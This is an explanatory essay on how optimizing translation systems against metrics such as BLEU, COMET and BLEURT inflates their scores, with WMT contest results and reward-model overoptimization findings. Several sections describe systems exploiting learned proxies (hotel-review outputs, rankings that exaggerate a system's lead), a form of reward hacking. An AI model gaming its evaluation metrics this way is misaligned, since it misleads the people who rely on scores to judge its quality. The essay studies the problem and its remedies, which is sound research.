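A metric can become misleading long before a system's output is obviously bad. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it "metric interference" when the same metric, or related ones, are used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. Their definition covers MERT, which they mention as an early example of using metrics in training.

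Their main experiment concerns a method of choosing translations called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system writes a pool of candidates, here 20. A metric scores each candidate against the others as if they were references, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average. No human translation is necessary, so a system can do this with new text. These are the results for English–Chinese:

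| Metric used to choose | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| BLEU | 44.3 | 43.0 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Outputs selected with COMET scored highest on COMET, and those selected with BLEURT scored highest on BLEURT, while their BLEU and chrF scores fell by about four or five points. The translations were not necessarily worse, since Pombal and colleagues cite several human evaluations in which people preferred translations selected this way with quality metrics. But the score from the metric used for selection no longer shows how large the improvement is.

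A sentence-by-sentence comparison of the changes in COMET and chrF showed the distortion. Switching to a larger model, without any selection, moved the two metrics in the same direction for more than 70 percent of sentences. When COMET chose the translations instead, sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. If two ordinary systems differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time. COMET scores were also too high relative to human ratings in data from the 2024 translation contest.

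Many researchers try to avoid the problem by evaluating with a different metric. This helps less than they might hope, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data. Selecting translations by BLEURT score also distorted their COMET scores, though less so.

Using a metric to select training data is a milder form of optimization. Systems trained on examples selected with a metric scored higher on that metric, but also on most others. BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2 when the data was selected with one learned metric.

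Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They used systems that made no use of COMET to learn how to predict a COMET score from the scores of other metrics, then replaced the actual score with the predicted one. This seems to recover very little of the accuracy lost to interference. On the 2024 contest data, agreement with human rankings rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all comparisons, and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems.

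### Contests with human judges

These distortions affected results in the 2024 edition of the annual translation contest that began as the Workshop on Machine Translation. A system that used COMET to choose its output came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

Before the 2025 human ratings were ready, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favor systems that used metrics to choose among candidate translations. The largest discrepancy between the automatic and human rankings that year involved Shy-hunyuan-MT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, the learned metric XCOMET and scores from a prompted language model.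 The automatic ranking combined five metrics, including a smaller version of XCOMET and the same kind of prompt with other language models.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The table shows how it did with human judges in five of those 15. Scores run from 0 to 100. The rankings include human translators, and a range of ranks means the judgments did not clearly separate the entries.

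| Language pair | Rank with human judges | Human score | Best machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

In the human evaluation, the system tied for first place in only two of the 15 language pairs, Italian and Korean. But it still performed well, with one of the five highest human scores in 11 pairs. Optimizing for metrics had evidently not ruined its translations, although the automatic ranking greatly exaggerated its lead.

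The Egyptian Arabic result probably has a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and several others also scored below 4 with human judges. The metrics seem to have missed this error whether or not anyone had optimized for them. For the other results, Kocmi and colleagues say only that training on metrics may explain the system's drop. They note similar drops for other entries, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose their output.

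Developers are still looking for better ways to select translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidates in pairs and vote for the best one. This clearly beat scoring each candidate separately in tests on the previous year's data. According to WMT (2026), the contest still relies on human evaluation.

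### Which differences matter?

The outcomes below range from harmless to ruinous, and no single factor accounts for all of them.

| Case | What optimization could change | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERT with BLEU | About 20 weights | Fixed formula | BLEU still ranked most systems sensibly |
| MERT with METEOR's ranking version | About 15 weights | Formula with settings fitted to human judgments | People clearly preferred BLEU tuning for Arabic |
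| Direct search for BLEU | Every phrase, with the test references visible | Fixed formula | Translations got worse |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Choice of response | Learned model | Gold score rose, then fell |
| Neural training on BLEURT | The whole network | Learned model | Hotel reviews when translating into German |
| MBR decoding with COMET | Choice among 20 candidates | Learned model | Usually better output, but inflated scores |
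| Shy-hunyuan-MT | The whole network | Two learned judges | Good output, but inflated scores |

BLEU worked well as a target for tuning twenty weights and badly as a target for a search that could change every phrase. This suggests that freedom to change the output matters, but the search also had access to the test references, which could explain some or all of the difference. Having few weights didn't make METEOR's ranking version a safe target either. Choosing among only 20 candidates was enough to inflate COMET scores, so limiting freedom may prevent gibberish without keeping the metric reliable.

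The MBR experiment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of a fixed and a learned metric, because it used BLEU and COMET to choose translations from the same kind of candidate pool. Choosing by COMET inflated the COMET score, but choosing by BLEU didn't raise the BLEU score, so we learn little from this about how BLEU behaves under strong optimization pressure. When Smith and colleagues applied strong pressure, BLEU failed too. Of the two learned metrics, BLEURT and COMET, only BLEURT led to hotel reviews.

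BLEU is crude, but its errors are predictable because it is a fixed count, and anyone can work out its flaws from the formula. Researchers who noticed that it tolerated deleted sentences could repair the brevity penalty in one line. BLEURT's errors depend on millions of trained weights, so nobody could have found the hotel review by inspecting its formula. Yan and colleagues found it only by optimizing hard against the metric.

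BLEU needs reference translations, so a tuned statistical system could not use it when translating new text. A reward model can score any response to any prompt. Best-of-n uses it on every new output, and reinforcement learning can use it on as many prompts as the developers can find. The direct search could use BLEU in a similar way because the program had access to the test references.

This difference probably explains more than whether the proxy is learned, though the two usually go together. It doesn't explain everything, because the BLEURT-trained system still produced hotel reviews when it translated new text without using BLEURT. The same flaw could be exploited on every sentence, so the system could learn to do so once and then do it everywhere, much as MERT could learn to exploit METEOR by making all translations longer.

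The earlier estimate of how much tuning can learn from the references also allows a rough comparison of how far each method moves a system from its starting point. Tuning twenty weights on a thousand sentences moves a system from a random choice of settings by a KL divergence of at most 0.14 per sentence, while best-of-1,024 sampling moves it by 5.9 on every sentence.

The figure is small because one set of weights governs all the sentences, so their translations can't change independently. Even so, changing the tuning target could alter most of a system's output. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. A small but well-aimed change can matter more than a large one, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score.

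**Fresh references or labels.** New test references protect against overfitting to old ones, but they leave BLEU's formula as it was. New human comparisons can do more for a reward model, because developers can collect them on the language model's latest responses and retrain the proxy where it has started to fail. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by

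$$\beta d \log k$$

With β at 0.25 and a total distance of 4, four stages would add about 1.4. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. With α unchanged, new labels would not remove the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

**Independent human checks** limit how long a bad result can go unnoticed, though they don't make a proxy any harder to exploit. The annual contests had human judges both in the years of statistical translation and in 2025, when the judges corrected Shy-hunyuan-MT's ranking. Most research papers had no such check, so a change that merely inflated BLEU could become part of the next system. Gao and colleagues could watch the gold score fall because consulting their judge cost almost nothing. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable curve for BLEU by having people rate one system's output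 at several levels of optimization, so we don't know how far MERT was from the point where quality would have started to fall.
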